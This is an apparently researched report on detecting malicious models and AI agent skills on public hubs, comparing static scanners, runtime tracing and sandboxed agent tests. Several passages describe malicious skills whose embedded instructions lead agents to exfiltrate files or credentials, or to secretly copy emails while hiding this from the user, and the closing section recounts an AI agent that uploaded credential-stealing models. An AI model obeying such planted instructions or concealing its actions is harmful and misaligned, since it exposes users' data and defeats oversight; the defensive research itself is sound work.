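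Koc and colleagues conclude from the low overlap that a registry should combine several kinds of scanner and ideally add sandbox tests, which they consider more accurate but expensive. Xiong and Zhang's figures give only modest support for combining these three scanners. Adding VirusTotal and static analysis to the language-model scanner raises the number of flagged skills in the pool from 97 to 122. The reviewers would have agreed with only about five of those 25 extra flags, though this is a rough estimate from a small sample. Five extra detections could still be worth having if they included the most harmful skills. But low overlap alone doesn't show that scanners complement each other, because they may just be making different mistakes.

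Xiong and Zhang don't name the language-model scanner in their results, but it could well be ClawScan, so its results shouldn't be read as SkillSpector's. It flagged about 37% of the skills that all three scanners covered. Three weeks earlier, ClawScan had given 38% of the registry a suspicious or malicious verdict, while SkillSpector had flagged 49%. If the scanner is ClawScan, its lead over VirusTotal and static analysis is less surprising, because ClawScan takes the other tools' findings into account.

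The pool is also small and unusual. It contains less than half a percent of the skills that the three scanners covered, and only ones that hadn't changed since March and whose files were all available. VirusTotal flagged 19% of the pool but only about 8% of the registry. The intervals in the table account for sampling within the pool, but not for differences between the pool and the rest of ClawHub.

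The study also does not measure malware detection. The reviewers flagged careless and poorly explained skills as well as malicious ones, and the pool may contain very few malicious skills. An antivirus engine that recognised every trojan on ClawHub and ignored everything else could have a sensitivity close to zero in this test. VirusTotal's 25% shows that its flags are a poor guide to which skills need human review, a task the engines were not built for.

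### Tests on malicious skills

Benchmarks with known malicious skills come closer to measuring malware detection, though attacks written for a test may not resemble real ones. *AgentTrap* (2026) packed each of 91 malicious and 50 benign skills into a deterministic ZIP archive and uploaded it to VirusTotal, much as ClawHub did. VirusTotal flagged none of the 141. A static scanner that searched for fixed text patterns flagged 31 of the malicious skills and 7 of the benign ones.

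The zero is to be expected from antivirus engines, since the skills were new and would have had no signatures. It would be more surprising if the test also counted Code Insight's verdicts. The people who designed the attacks also set up a language model to review the same files, and it flagged 80 of the 91 malicious skills and only 2 of the 50 benign ones. That is an impressive result, but the model may do less well on attacks they did not anticipate.

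Results for the specialised skill scanners vary widely. On the test set in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) that draws on separate sources, Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.1% of benign ones. SkillSpector also missed nearly all the malicious skills and raised few false alarms, yet on ClawHub it flagged almost half of all skills and a third of the clean ones. The two sets of skills differ, but a different configuration or threshold for what counts as a flag probably explains part of the gap. SkillFortify did little better than chance on three other test sets from the same benchmark, catching between 55% and 58% of malicious skills and flagging between 42% and 49% of benign ones.

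A.I.G, the Tencent scanner that OpenClaw now lists among ClawHub's audit tools, has done much better on its maker's own benchmark. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes 5,520 test cases drawn from 62,652 skills on several marketplaces. With the strongest language models, A.I.G achieved an F1 score above 0.98. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is a perfect score.)

A.I.G's results on other benchmarks can depend heavily on the model it uses. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that on one benchmark A.I.G caught 73% of malicious skills with Qwen3.6, 47% with GPT-5.4, and less than 10% with DeepSeek-V4. On the other six benchmarks it caught at least 79% with each of these models. A registry would therefore need to test the exact combination of scanner and model it runs, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

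Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* examined skills labelled malicious that scanners had missed and found six with no identifiable malicious content. These six accounted for 65 apparent misses across eight scanner configurations. SkillSpector did miss one malicious skill, because the skill's README file exceeded the scanner's size limit. The padded skill on ClawHub exploited the same weakness.

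Nobody seems to have published a comparison of ClawHub's current set of scanners with human reviewers. Xiong and Zhang's rates are for the June system, which included VirusTotal but not A.I.G.

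## Running a model to see what it does: ModelShield

ModelShield, which Ali and Case described in November 2026, checks a model by loading and running it. It records the model's system calls and compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. A program makes a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or sends data over a network.

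### From file to verdict

ModelShield first identifies the model's format, because each format needs different software to load it. It reads any configuration files and compares the file's extension with a list of 36 formats from 17 frameworks (software libraries for building and running models). Some extensions cover several formats, so it also checks the first bytes of the file. At this stage it makes a few structural checks without running anything, such as flagging files under 1 KB, which are too small to be real models, and files with an embedded program.

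Some payloads run only when the model processes an input, so ModelShield generates a suitable one, such as a random image for a vision model or a sequence of tokens (pieces of words) for a language model. It takes the input's type and size from the configuration if it can. Otherwise it uses the framework's defaults or guesses from the folder's name.

ModelShield then loads and runs the model in a separate process, with limits on processor time, memory, open files and child processes. The parent process collects the recording continuously, so the evidence is not lost if the payload crashes the model. Ali and Case ran all of this inside virtual machines that held no sensitive data.

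The recording uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. A raw system call may refer to a file only by a temporary number, so ModelShield keeps track of which number belongs to which file. It also copies network addresses before they disappear from memory. Ali and Case say that a payload can detect some older tracing tools but not eBPF monitoring.

ModelShield then attributes each system call to the operation that caused it. It replaces the framework's loading and running functions with wrappers that do the same job but also give the kernel a tag, which identifies the operation and whether the model is loading or running. Every system call from the same thread (a single line of execution within a program) then carries the tag. If the thread starts another thread or program, ModelShield passes the tag on, so it can follow a payload that launches a command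 shell, which then launches something else.

Finally, ModelShield compares the tagged calls with its patterns. It checks loading and running separately because calls that are normal in one can be suspicious in the other. The patterns fall into eight classes, including ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and remote control of the computer. The largest class, with 83 patterns, covers the theft of sensitive information.

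### How a pattern recognises a stolen credential

One of those 83 patterns describes a payload that reads a credentials file and sends the contents away. The pattern matches only if all four of its steps occur in order.

| Step | What the process does | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a credential file, such as a private login key | The path is on a list of sensitive files |
| 2 | Reads the file | It is the same file as in step 1 |
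| 3 | Connects to another machine | The address is outside the test machine |
| 4 | Sends data | It uses the connection from step 3, and the amount of data fits what it read in step 2 |

The amounts don't have to be equal, because software often encodes data before sending it. Base64, a common text encoding, would turn a 3,000-byte key file into 4,000 bytes, and hexadecimal would turn it into 6,000. The web request around the data adds a little more. ModelShield allows for these increases, so it would count a 4,300-byte message as a match but not a 200-byte one.

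Without the size check, harmless activity could look like sending a stolen file to an unknown server. For example, a model's software might read a system file to look up a network name and then, for an unrelated reason, connect to a server to download weights.

For the same reason, ModelShield generally doesn't flag a process just for opening a sensitive file. One of the exceptions is a pattern that matches whenever a process opens and reads a credential file while the model is running, but not while it is loading.

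The patterns cover only behaviour that somebody has thought of, so Ali and Case also gave GPT-5.5 the recordings of 10,000 models that ModelShield had labelled benign. GPT-5.5 found one that ran a system command when loaded, and they added a pattern for it. GPT-5.5 also confidently flagged a harmless model as malicious because its software had searched the same folders twice. A person reviewed each flagged model before any pattern changed, so these errors took time to check but didn't affect the scanner's verdicts.

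### Separating the model from its surroundings

Attributing system calls to the model or the framework matters because most calls during loading come from the framework. ModelTracer, the earlier system whose flags were 84% false positives, did not separate the two. It looked for a short list of suspicious calls and commands, such as those that open a network connection or start a program.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, traced one of these false alarms. ModelTracer flagged a sentiment-analysis model because the process opened a network socket during loading. The model had no payload. A Python library had opened the socket when the framework imported it, and presumably would have done so for any model that needed that library.

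Their own tool, RE-MOAT, avoids the problem by loading the libraries before it starts recording. It then treats any action as suspicious unless it is on a list of what a framework normally does in each phase. The list has 27 distinct entries across PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow. ModelShield does roughly the opposite, since it lists bad behaviour and ignores the rest.

DynaHug, a third approach, learns how models normally behave when loaded. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, took the 2,000 most-liked PyTorch models for a task such as text generation, loaded each in a sandbox, and counted how often each kind of system call occurred. They trained a classifier on these counts to draw a boundary around the benign examples. DynaHug treats a new model as malicious if its counts fall outside the boundary.

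In the researchers' own tests, the text-generation version of DynaHug wrongly flagged 1 of 2,025 benign models and caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious ones, though 2,000 of the malicious models were benign models into which the researchers had inserted payloads. When Ali and Case tried DynaHug on a different collection of 336 files, it flagged every one, including 252 benign files. They attribute this to using a classifier trained on text-generation models, which classified models for other tasks as abnormal.

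That is probably only part of the reason. In another of their tests, DynaHug gave every file the same confidence score, including a benign PyTorch model. A classifier that responds to differences between models should not do this. Nambiar and colleagues warn that the recordings depend on the software environment and the hardware, so perhaps everything recorded on Ali and Case's machines looked abnormal. Either way, a hub could not train DynaHug once and install it anywhere. The hub would need to collect benign examples on its own machines and check the results again after software updates.

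ModelShield's attribution should make it less sensitive to such changes, but attribution is less precise than the name suggests. PyTorch's own code runs inside the loading function, so its routine file reads carry the same tag as a payload's. If a call has no tag and ModelShield can't trace its parent, it assigns the call to whatever model is under analysis. ModelShield therefore relies heavily on its patterns to tell malicious activity from normal activity. Ali and Case don't report a test with attribution switched off, so it's hard to say how much it contributes to the low rate of false alarms.

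### A benchmark of 336 files

The 336 files come from *PickleBall* (2025), the paper on the tool that blocks functions a model doesn't need. Of these, 252 are benign models made with 16 libraries, each with at least 100 downloads a month. The other 84 are malicious. Two existing scanners had identified 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) |
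|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Loads the model | 84 | 252 |
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | Restricts loading | 84 | 51 |

ModelShield was the only tool with no false positives, but it caught just 56% of the malicious files, compared with 94% for PickleScan. On these figures alone, most hubs would probably prefer PickleScan. It caught 32 more malicious files and raised 16 false alarms, which people could review in an afternoon.

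The comparison favours scanners that read files, because scanners had already flagged nearly all the malicious examples. A file that every scanner of the time missed was unlikely to be in the collection. The files have also been public for a while, so scanner developers have had time to update their rules.

Test results also depend on the setup. Ali and Case found that Fickling, Trail of Bits' pickle scanner, flagged all 252 benign files but only 2 of the 84 malicious ones. Digregorio and colleagues tested it on almost the same files, and it flagged every malicious file and 96 benign ones. They used a different version, and Fickling can either analyse a file or block unsafe operations while the file loads, so the two teams may have measured different things.

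Zero false positives among 252 files is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of benign models would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 252. On a hub with more than three million models, a 1% error rate would produce over 30,000 false alarms.

### Why ModelShield missed 37 files

Ali and Case went through all 37 misses and found that none involved a malicious pattern that ModelShield recorded but failed to flag:

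| Reason | Files |
|---|---|
| The code ran but only printed a message | 16 |
| The code ran but did something else they considered harmless, such as writing a small text file | 7 |
| The payload needed a Python package that was not installed | 5 |
| The payload was for Windows | 4 |
| The payload was broken, or needed a file that was missing | 4 |
| The file had no payload, and its label was wrong | 1 |

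Whether the 23 files in the top two rows count as misses depends on the purpose of the scan. They are mostly demonstrations, and a model that prints a greeting doesn't hurt the person who loads it. But the uploader could replace the greeting with something worse, so a hub might reasonably want to know that a model runs arbitrary code when it loads. Unlike PickleScan, ModelShield would not give that warning.

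The nine files that failed because of the test environment are more worrying, since they could have worked on someone else's computer. When Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught all five of the files that needed them. It still could not catch the four Windows payloads, because it runs on Linux. Without the 23 harmless files, the four other files that failed and the mislabelled one, 56 malicious files remain. ModelShield caught 47 of them at first (84%) and 52 with the missing packages installed (93%).

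RE-MOAT's results also depend on how the files are labelled. Digregorio and colleagues dropped three Windows payloads from the collection, corrected the mislabelled file and installed the packages that the rest needed. RE-MOAT then produced no false positives and missed 21 of 80 malicious files. Eighteen of the 21 do little more than print a message, and none of the 21 met the researchers' own definition of malicious. Unlike ModelShield, RE-MOAT caught the files that wrote small text files, because its list of normal actions does not include writing an unexpected file, even a harmless one.

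For comparison, general antivirus engines seem to do badly on this kind of malware. Nambiar and colleagues uploaded five known malicious models from the MalHug collection to VirusTotal, and none of its 64 engines flagged any of them. Five files are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the names of several suggest they were demonstrations. A hash lookup for any of the five would now return a record with no detections, unless the engines have changed their verdicts since.

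### Scanning 145,000 uploads

Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield detected 41 malicious models among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, and none among the 30,000 from ModelScope, a Chinese hub, or the 10,000 from Kaggle.

Most of the 41 appear to be researchers' tests. The names of 33 contain "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution), and one account uploaded nine of them. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's computer. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. If only those two count, the rate on Hugging Face falls from about one model in 2,600 to one in 52,500. That is close to the one in 45,000 for altered GGUF repositories, although the two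 scans looked for different things.

The model with the reverse shell was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2, which should have come with about 300 MB of weights. Its weights file was 10.2 KB. None of the Hub's scanners had flagged it, but comparing the expected and actual sizes would have shown that something was wrong, without running the model.

The test uploads also affect the comparison with other scanners. Of the 41 models, ModelScan flagged 12, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. Twelve of the models have ModelScan or PickleScan in their names, and most of those names also indicate that the model bypasses the scanner. These two tools predictably did poorly on files that people had designed to get past them. ModelShield's score of 41 out of 41 means little, because the list consists of 40 models it had detected and one that GPT-5.5 found after ModelShield had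 passed it.

In Ali and Case's breakdown by format, at least one of ModelAudit and Fickling flagged each of the 41 models. ModelAudit missed three, all plain pickle files, and Fickling flagged every plain pickle file. The breakdown therefore doesn't support their claim that ModelShield caught models which no other scanner they tested had detected. ModelShield's advantage in this scan was that it caught all 41 without a large number of false alarms.

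The field scan is more convincing than the benchmark on false alarms. Ali and Case report in *The Model Is the Malware*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, that people confirmed all the detections. If this includes everything ModelShield flagged, it raised no false alarms in 145,000 models.

Ali and Case list 19 of the 41 malicious models under the running phase, but the share that act only after loading is probably lower. The reverse shell is one of the 19 because ModelShield labelled the programs the shell launched as part of the running phase, yet their detailed recording shows that it started as the software loaded the file. The share matters when choosing a scanner, because tools like DynaHug only load a model, while running one takes extra time and needs a suitable input.

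Ali and Case continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, covering 224,164 models and detecting another 105 malicious ones. They again describe two as real malware. One started command shells while loading. The other was disguised as a version of Llama, searched the user's command history for credentials and opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face disabled access to the fake Llama model after Ali and Case reported it.

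### Checking what ModelShield missed

To find out how many malicious models ModelShield overlooked, which none of these figures shows, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and manually inspected the 565 that at least one scanner flagged. Only 8 were malicious. The other 557 used functions on the scanners' lists for innocent purposes.

ModelShield caught five of the eight. Two of the others crashed the framework before their payloads could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing else with it, so it didn't complete a pattern.

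Five out of eight is 62.5%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 85%. It could also be lower, because the check only covered files that a static scanner had flagged. The count would not include a malicious model that avoided both the static scanners and ModelShield.

The check gives a good idea of how much work static scanners create. A reviewer had to inspect about 70 flagged models for each malicious one. If the same proportions held for all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, reviewers would have roughly 185,000 flags to inspect, of which about 2,600 would be correct. Many of those 2,600 would presumably be researchers' tests too.

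Static scanners are also easier to fool with disguised payloads. In a separate test, ModelShield caught all 29 disguised malicious files, and none of the four static scanners did.

### The cost of running every model

ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and 90% of scans finished within 35.5 seconds. The mean was higher than the median because a few models took several minutes.

| Tool | Median (seconds) | Mean (seconds) | 90% finish within (seconds) |
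|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 12.34 | 17.79 | 35.47 |
| DynaHug | 3.54 | 9.55 | 19.98 |
| ModelAudit | 2.45 | 5.60 | 11.05 |
| ModelScan | 2.33 | 3.44 | 4.46 |
| PickleScan | 0.07 | 3.26 | 4.08 |
| Fickling | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The mean determines how many models one copy of ModelShield can process in a day. Düzgün's count of public model repositories then gives the time for the whole Hub:

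```
models per day  = 86,400 seconds / 17.79 seconds  ≈ 4,856
time for Hub    = 3,273,389 / 4,856               ≈ 674 instance-days
```

An instance-day is one copy running for one day, so 100 copies would need about a week. In Ali and Case's tests, each copy had a virtual machine with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A company of Hugging Face's size could afford a hundred of these machines.

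Keeping up with new models would be much easier than scanning the old ones. Hugging Face counted about 2.2 million models and datasets combined in October 2025, so it must have gained at least a million model repositories in the 13 months before Düzgün's count. That is an average of about 2,700 a day, which a single copy could handle if each repository needed only one scan. In practice a hub would need several copies, because some repositories contain many models and owners upload new versions.

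These estimates exclude download time. By Faisal's figures, a repository with GGUF files averages about 11 GB. At 100 MB per second, downloading this takes nearly two minutes, far longer than the typical scan. A hub, unlike an outside researcher, could avoid most of this delay by scanning files where it stores them.

ModelShield also skips files over 5 GB and stops a run after 300 seconds. Ali and Case don't report how many models the size limit excluded. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 GB in a common format, so the limit could rule out many popular models unless their makers split the weights into smaller files. A larger limit would require more memory and time, since the software has to load the weights before running the model.

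Ali and Case recommend using static and runtime analysis together. One way would be to scan every model with Fickling and ModelAudit, which between them flagged all 41 malicious models, and then run only the models that either tool flags. That would have meant running at most 565 models in the 10,000-model check. The average time per model would fall from 17.8 seconds to about 6.8, and the total for the whole Hub from 674 instance-days to about 260.

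Letting ModelShield clear the flagged models automatically would be risky, though. In the same check, this would have removed all or nearly all of the 557 false alarms, but it would also have approved three of the eight malicious models. A safer rule would be to block the models ModelShield confirms as malicious and leave the rest in a queue for human review, perhaps starting with those that crashed or didn't finish.

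### Payloads that stay inactive during the test

Ali and Case acknowledge that a payload may run only on a particular input, on a particular kind of computer or at a later date. ModelShield's random image or string of tokens is unlikely to match a carefully chosen trigger. Its five prepared software environments cover the frameworks used by 99.8% of the models in the scan, but they can't include every package that a payload might need.

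An attacker can also write a payload that checks for a test machine and does nothing if it finds one. Digregorio and colleagues say that RE-MOAT has no specific defence against this, and that they know of no models on public hubs that do it. Nambiar and colleagues tried a few such payloads on DynaHug, including one that checked for a virtual machine and one that delayed its attack, and DynaHug detected them all. The checks themselves required unusual system calls, and DynaHug flags anything unusual. ModelShield might not react to the same checks, because it flags only complete malicious patterns.

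A model that fails because of a missing package at least leaves some evidence. RE-MOAT records these failures and gives the models no verdict. In a scan of 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face, it excluded about 12% and flagged 23 of the remaining 77,974. Digregorio and colleagues confirmed that all 23 were malicious. A hub that used runtime analysis should likewise label models that fail this way as untested.

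ModelShield would not have caught the five altered GGUF models that Düzgün reported in November, because it cannot load GGUF files. Adding GGUF support would probably not be enough. Those attacks cause harm only when a user or an AI agent acts on the model's output, so ModelShield would record a model loading normally and producing text, and it has no pattern for checking the content of that text. A test would catch the attack only if it also gave the text to an agent that could act on it.

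## Running an agent skill in a sandbox

A skill is harder to run than a model or an ordinary program, because much of it is text, and nothing happens until an AI agent reads the text and acts on it. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations. Its instructions tell the agent to run a "backup" script on each edited file, and the script uploads the file to an outside server. A sandbox that ran the script alone would record almost nothing, because the script prints a short usage message and stops when it isn't given a file. The theft happens only when an agent follows the instructions and passes an edited presentation to the script.

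To test a skill in a sandbox, a tester has to supply an agent, a plausible user request, and some files and accounts for the agent to work with. Lan and Xiao (2026) point out in *Runtime Skill Audit* that both the request and the surroundings can change what a skill does. One of their examples is a file organiser with a hidden rule that picks out a common type of settings file and sends the matches away for "review". The rule has no effect in an empty test folder and does harm only if the folder contains something sensitive, such as a file of login details.

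The agent adds a source of uncertainty that loading a malicious pickle doesn't have. It may overlook an instruction, refuse to follow it, or take different steps when given the same request again.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community sites that index skills stored on GitHub. They narrowed the collection in stages:

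| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the two sites | 98,380 | |
| Static analysis found a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Running the skill produced a warning sign | 762 | 17.8% |
| Two reviewers confirmed that it was malicious | 157 | 20.6% |

In the static stage, Liu and colleagues searched scripts for suspicious code and used GPT-5.2 to look for harmful instructions in the text. They then put each of the 4,287 candidates in a container (an isolated environment on a shared machine) with 2 GB of memory and a 60-second time limit. They planted fake passwords and keys there and recorded network traffic, system calls and file changes.

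They activated each skill three to five times with varying inputs. Some runs used the entry points in the skill's documentation, and others used requests that GPT-5.2 wrote from the skill's description, including typical, unusual and hostile ones. A skill went to manual review if it sent out a fake credential, contacted an address its documentation didn't mention, unpacked hidden code, or unexpectedly tried to gain administrator rights.

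Two researchers then examined the recordings and the code of all 762 skills and compared what each skill did with what it claimed to do. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought this at least probable. Most of the 605 they didn't confirm were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers, diagnostic tools and programs for testing a network's defences. A smaller number contained dormant or unfinished code that did nothing malicious during the test.

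A site that automatically blocked every skill with a runtime warning would therefore have blocked almost four unconfirmed skills for each confirmed one.

The test also missed malicious skills, though it is hard to say how many. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They judged that 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session, 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 93.2% contained triggers that the 60-second test had not activated. In an appendix, they call this last group "dormant malware". If that is right, the collection held about 3,850 more malicious skills, and the malicious share was around 4% rather than 0.16%.

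That seems too high. Legitimate software contains many conditions that a short test won't meet, and a reviewer can find a condition in the code more easily than work out its purpose. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat 157 as a lower bound, but the sample doesn't give a reliable upper bound.

Liu and colleagues list the operating system, the monitoring tools and the model that wrote the test requests, but they don't name an agent that read the skills during the runs. Of the 632 weaknesses they labelled in the malicious skills, 84% were in SKILL.md. If the containers ran only the bundled scripts, a skill that worked entirely through its instructions was unlikely to produce a warning sign. The results also depend heavily on one publisher, who made 85 of the 157 skills from a template, imitating well-known brands.

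### What counts as proof when the agent refuses

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June, contains 3,944 malicious skills. A language model wrote 3,214 of them by inserting known attacks into ordinary skills. Guo and colleagues needed to check that each of these worked, so they ran an agent in a sandbox.

They installed each generated skill in a container with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and gave the agent an innocent request that matched the skill's stated purpose. For up to 360 seconds, they recorded the system calls of the agent and of every program it started. Two checks followed:

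1. A program searched the recording for signs that the skill's generator had listed in advance, such as a particular file path, command or server address.
2. GPT-5.4-mini read a summary of the recording and judged whether the expected behaviour had occurred.

A skill passed if the first check found a match or if GPT-5.4-mini confirmed the behaviour with a confidence of at least 0.7. If a skill failed, the generator received an explanation and could try again, up to three times. A skill needed only one confirmed expected behaviour to pass, so a pass doesn't prove that the whole attack succeeded. Still, the typical attack in code left seven matching pieces of evidence.

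Attacks that only change how the agent thinks or answers leave no such trail. For attacks carried by instructions, GPT-5.4-mini classified the agent's written output as "triggered" if the agent's behaviour changed as intended, "detected" if it noticed the instruction and refused, or "ineffective" if it carried on normally. Both "triggered" and "detected" counted as passes.

Counting a refusal as a verified attack makes sense for a collection of malicious skills, because an instruction to steal passwords is malicious whether or not a particular agent obeys it. Guo and colleagues verified 94.5% of the generated attacks in code and 75.8% of those in instructions. The second figure includes refusals, so the agent obeyed fewer than 75.8% of the malicious instructions, perhaps far fewer.

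Researchers disagree about how to classify a skill when the agent refuses to carry out a step. Lan and Xiao label the skill malicious if the recording shows a harmful instruction, and note separately that the agent blocked it. Zhao and colleagues count a refusal as inconclusive, because the suspicious step never ran. A refusal seems a good reason for a registry to have someone look at the skill, but not to block it automatically, because a cautious agent might also refuse to use a legitimate tool for testing network defences.

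Besides generated skills, *MalSkillBench* includes 703 malicious skills that attackers had published. VirusTotal flagged 87.9% of these but only 21.6% of the whole malicious set. Most of the published skills told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, and had already appeared in public reports or came from the same accounts as skills that had. VirusTotal flagged only 4 of 4,000 benign skills, but that result is partly circular because the benign skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which probably included VirusTotal at the time.

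### What running a skill adds to reading it

The most direct measurement comes from a November study, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026). It gave the same language-model system different evidence about 140 skills, 80 of them malicious, and compared its verdicts.

| Evidence the system received | Malicious skills missed (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | F1 score |
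|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 26 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static findings | 52 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and sandbox evidence | 17 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 12 | 5 | 0.89 |

Adding sandbox evidence reduced missed detections and false alarms, especially false alarms. Static findings alone hurt detection by making the system so conservative that it missed almost two-thirds of the malicious skills. Combined with the sandbox evidence, they helped it catch five more malicious skills. The full system caught 85% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 8% of benign ones.

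Some of this improvement may not come from running the skills, however. The agent in the sandbox was Claude Opus 4.8, which was told to try out each skill safely with dummy data, skip any harmful steps, and record what it skipped and why. The "sandbox evidence" therefore included Claude's opinion of the skill's text, and Claude was probably more capable than the Qwen models that gave the verdicts. Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test how much Claude's notes would have helped if it had only read the skills. That comparison would be easy to add and would make the result much more informative.

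The system can also reach the wrong verdict despite having better evidence. One of the five false alarms was a research tool that installed a program from its maker's website and used a key to log in to an online service. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold of 35 for malicious behaviour, and the system described the installation as benign in one of its findings. The final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92.

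Zhao and colleagues' system, from October, relies mainly on static analysis. It translates a skill's instructions into simple operations, such as reading a file or sending data, and connects them to the operations in the skill's scripts. In the PowerPoint example, this lets it follow the presentation from the editing step to the upload. On a test set of 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, the static analysis caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious ones across five language models, and 80.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious.

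Zhao and colleagues then applied it to 66,157 skills from ClawHub, and it flagged 2,473. They ran every flagged skill with an agent, reviewed the evidence by hand, and confirmed 627 as malicious, about a quarter. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of the malicious skills. The researchers don't report separately how many of the 627 the sandbox confirmed, so the result doesn't show how much running the skills contributed.

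Their method of running the skills is still useful because the static findings determine the test. If a skill appears to steal private login keys, the agent gets an ordinary task that involves such a key, and the sandbox contains a fake one in the expected place. The fakes are unique to each run, so if one later appears in an outgoing message, it shows which skill leaked it.

Fixed rules then sort each finding into "confirmed", "refuted" or "inconclusive". A finding counts as refuted only if the suspicious step definitely ran, the monitoring was complete, and the predicted harm did not occur, so a test that never reached the suspicious step can't be mistaken for a clean result.

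Lan and Xiao report accuracy similar to Truong-Le and colleagues' for a system that also plans its tests around each skill. It caught 88% of 50 malicious skills and flagged 8% of 50 benign ones, while the best static scanner in their comparison caught 70% and flagged 12%. They also had an automated attacker rewrite 20 malicious skills over several rounds. The static scanners mostly failed after one or two rounds, but the sandbox still caught 19 or 20 of the skills each time. The test favoured the sandbox, though, because the attacker kept the versions that best fooled the static scanners and did not try to fool the sandbox.

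### Separating the skill from the agent

If an agent opens a private file while using a skill, the skill may not be the cause, because agents also explore folders and contact websites on their own. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, address this by running the same task with and without the skill, both in an ordinary environment and in one with added bait, such as a fake password file that the task doesn't require. This makes four runs in total.

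SkillSentry ignores anything that also happens without the skill. It reports any other action as a violation only if the action was completed, can be traced to the skill's contents, and wasn't necessary for the advertised task. On one benchmark, it caught 96% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged about 4% of benign ones. Scanners that used a language model or an agent to read the package flagged 43% to 54% of the benign skills.

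On skills from another benchmark, *MalSkillBench*, reading a skill worked as well as running it. An OpenClaw agent that only read each package caught 98.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 3.9% of the benign ones, while SkillSentry, which runs them, caught 94.7% and flagged 2.3%. Running worked much better when Li and colleagues tested skills that had been rewritten to hide their purpose. In four such tests, the OpenClaw agent caught at most 22% of the malicious skills, while SkillSentry caught between 76% and 100%. As with models, the best reason to run a skill seems to be that its author may have disguised it.

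Testing new skills in a sandbox should be manageable. Truong-Le and colleagues allow up to five minutes per run, so one sandbox could test at least 288 skills a day. ClawHub was gaining roughly 500 skills a day in February. Two sandboxes could run each of these once, and seven could run each one four times, as SkillSentry requires. These estimates exclude language model fees and the time the models take to reach a verdict.

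### Why one quiet run proves little

Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once, and they warn that a run without malicious actions is not enough to call a skill benign. The agent might have behaved differently on a second run. If an agent follows a harmful instruction in 40% of runs, a single run would miss the attack 60% of the time, but five independent runs would all miss it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08).

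Repeating the test doesn't help if the attack depends on a condition that the sandbox never meets. One of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed downloads a second program only if it is running with administrator rights, on a company's live server, and outside working hours. Testing it repeatedly on an ordinary machine at midday would never activate the download. SkillSentry reads the skill first and tries to create the conditions it finds there. A trigger hidden well enough to be missed in the reading could therefore go undetected in the sandbox too.

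The summary an agent usually gives of its run is weaker evidence than the recording. For example, an agent's statement that it refused to send passwords doesn't show that the skill asked for them. Truong-Le and colleagues give such a statement weight only if they can find the instruction in the skill's files, and they keep it separate from actions in the system-call, network and file records. Li and colleagues also disregard the agent's account unless there is a visible result, such as a changed file.

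It is more dangerous for an agent's summary to omit an action than to report one that never happened, because a skill can tell the agent to hide what it does. Liu and colleagues found an email skill that instructed the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address, without asking the user or mentioning it in the conversation. An agent that obeyed would leave the copy out of its summary, but a record of the outgoing email would still list the extra recipient.

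## How long a malicious upload goes unflagged

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported that an AI agent had published credential-stealing models on the Hugging Face Hub that day. JFrog titled its post *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, because the first passwords the malware stole were the agent's own. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings, which give this timeline:

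| Time since the first upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A new account publishes a supposed version of Llama 3.2 whose files contain a credential stealer |
| 14 seconds | The stealer runs on the machine that made it and sends what it finds to the Hub |
| During the next few hours | The account uploads nine malformed repositories to test how software loads one component of a model |
| About 5 hours | The account, now under another name, publishes a second model, and the Hub shows no warning |
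| Later the same day | Hugging Face disables all 13 of the account's repositories |

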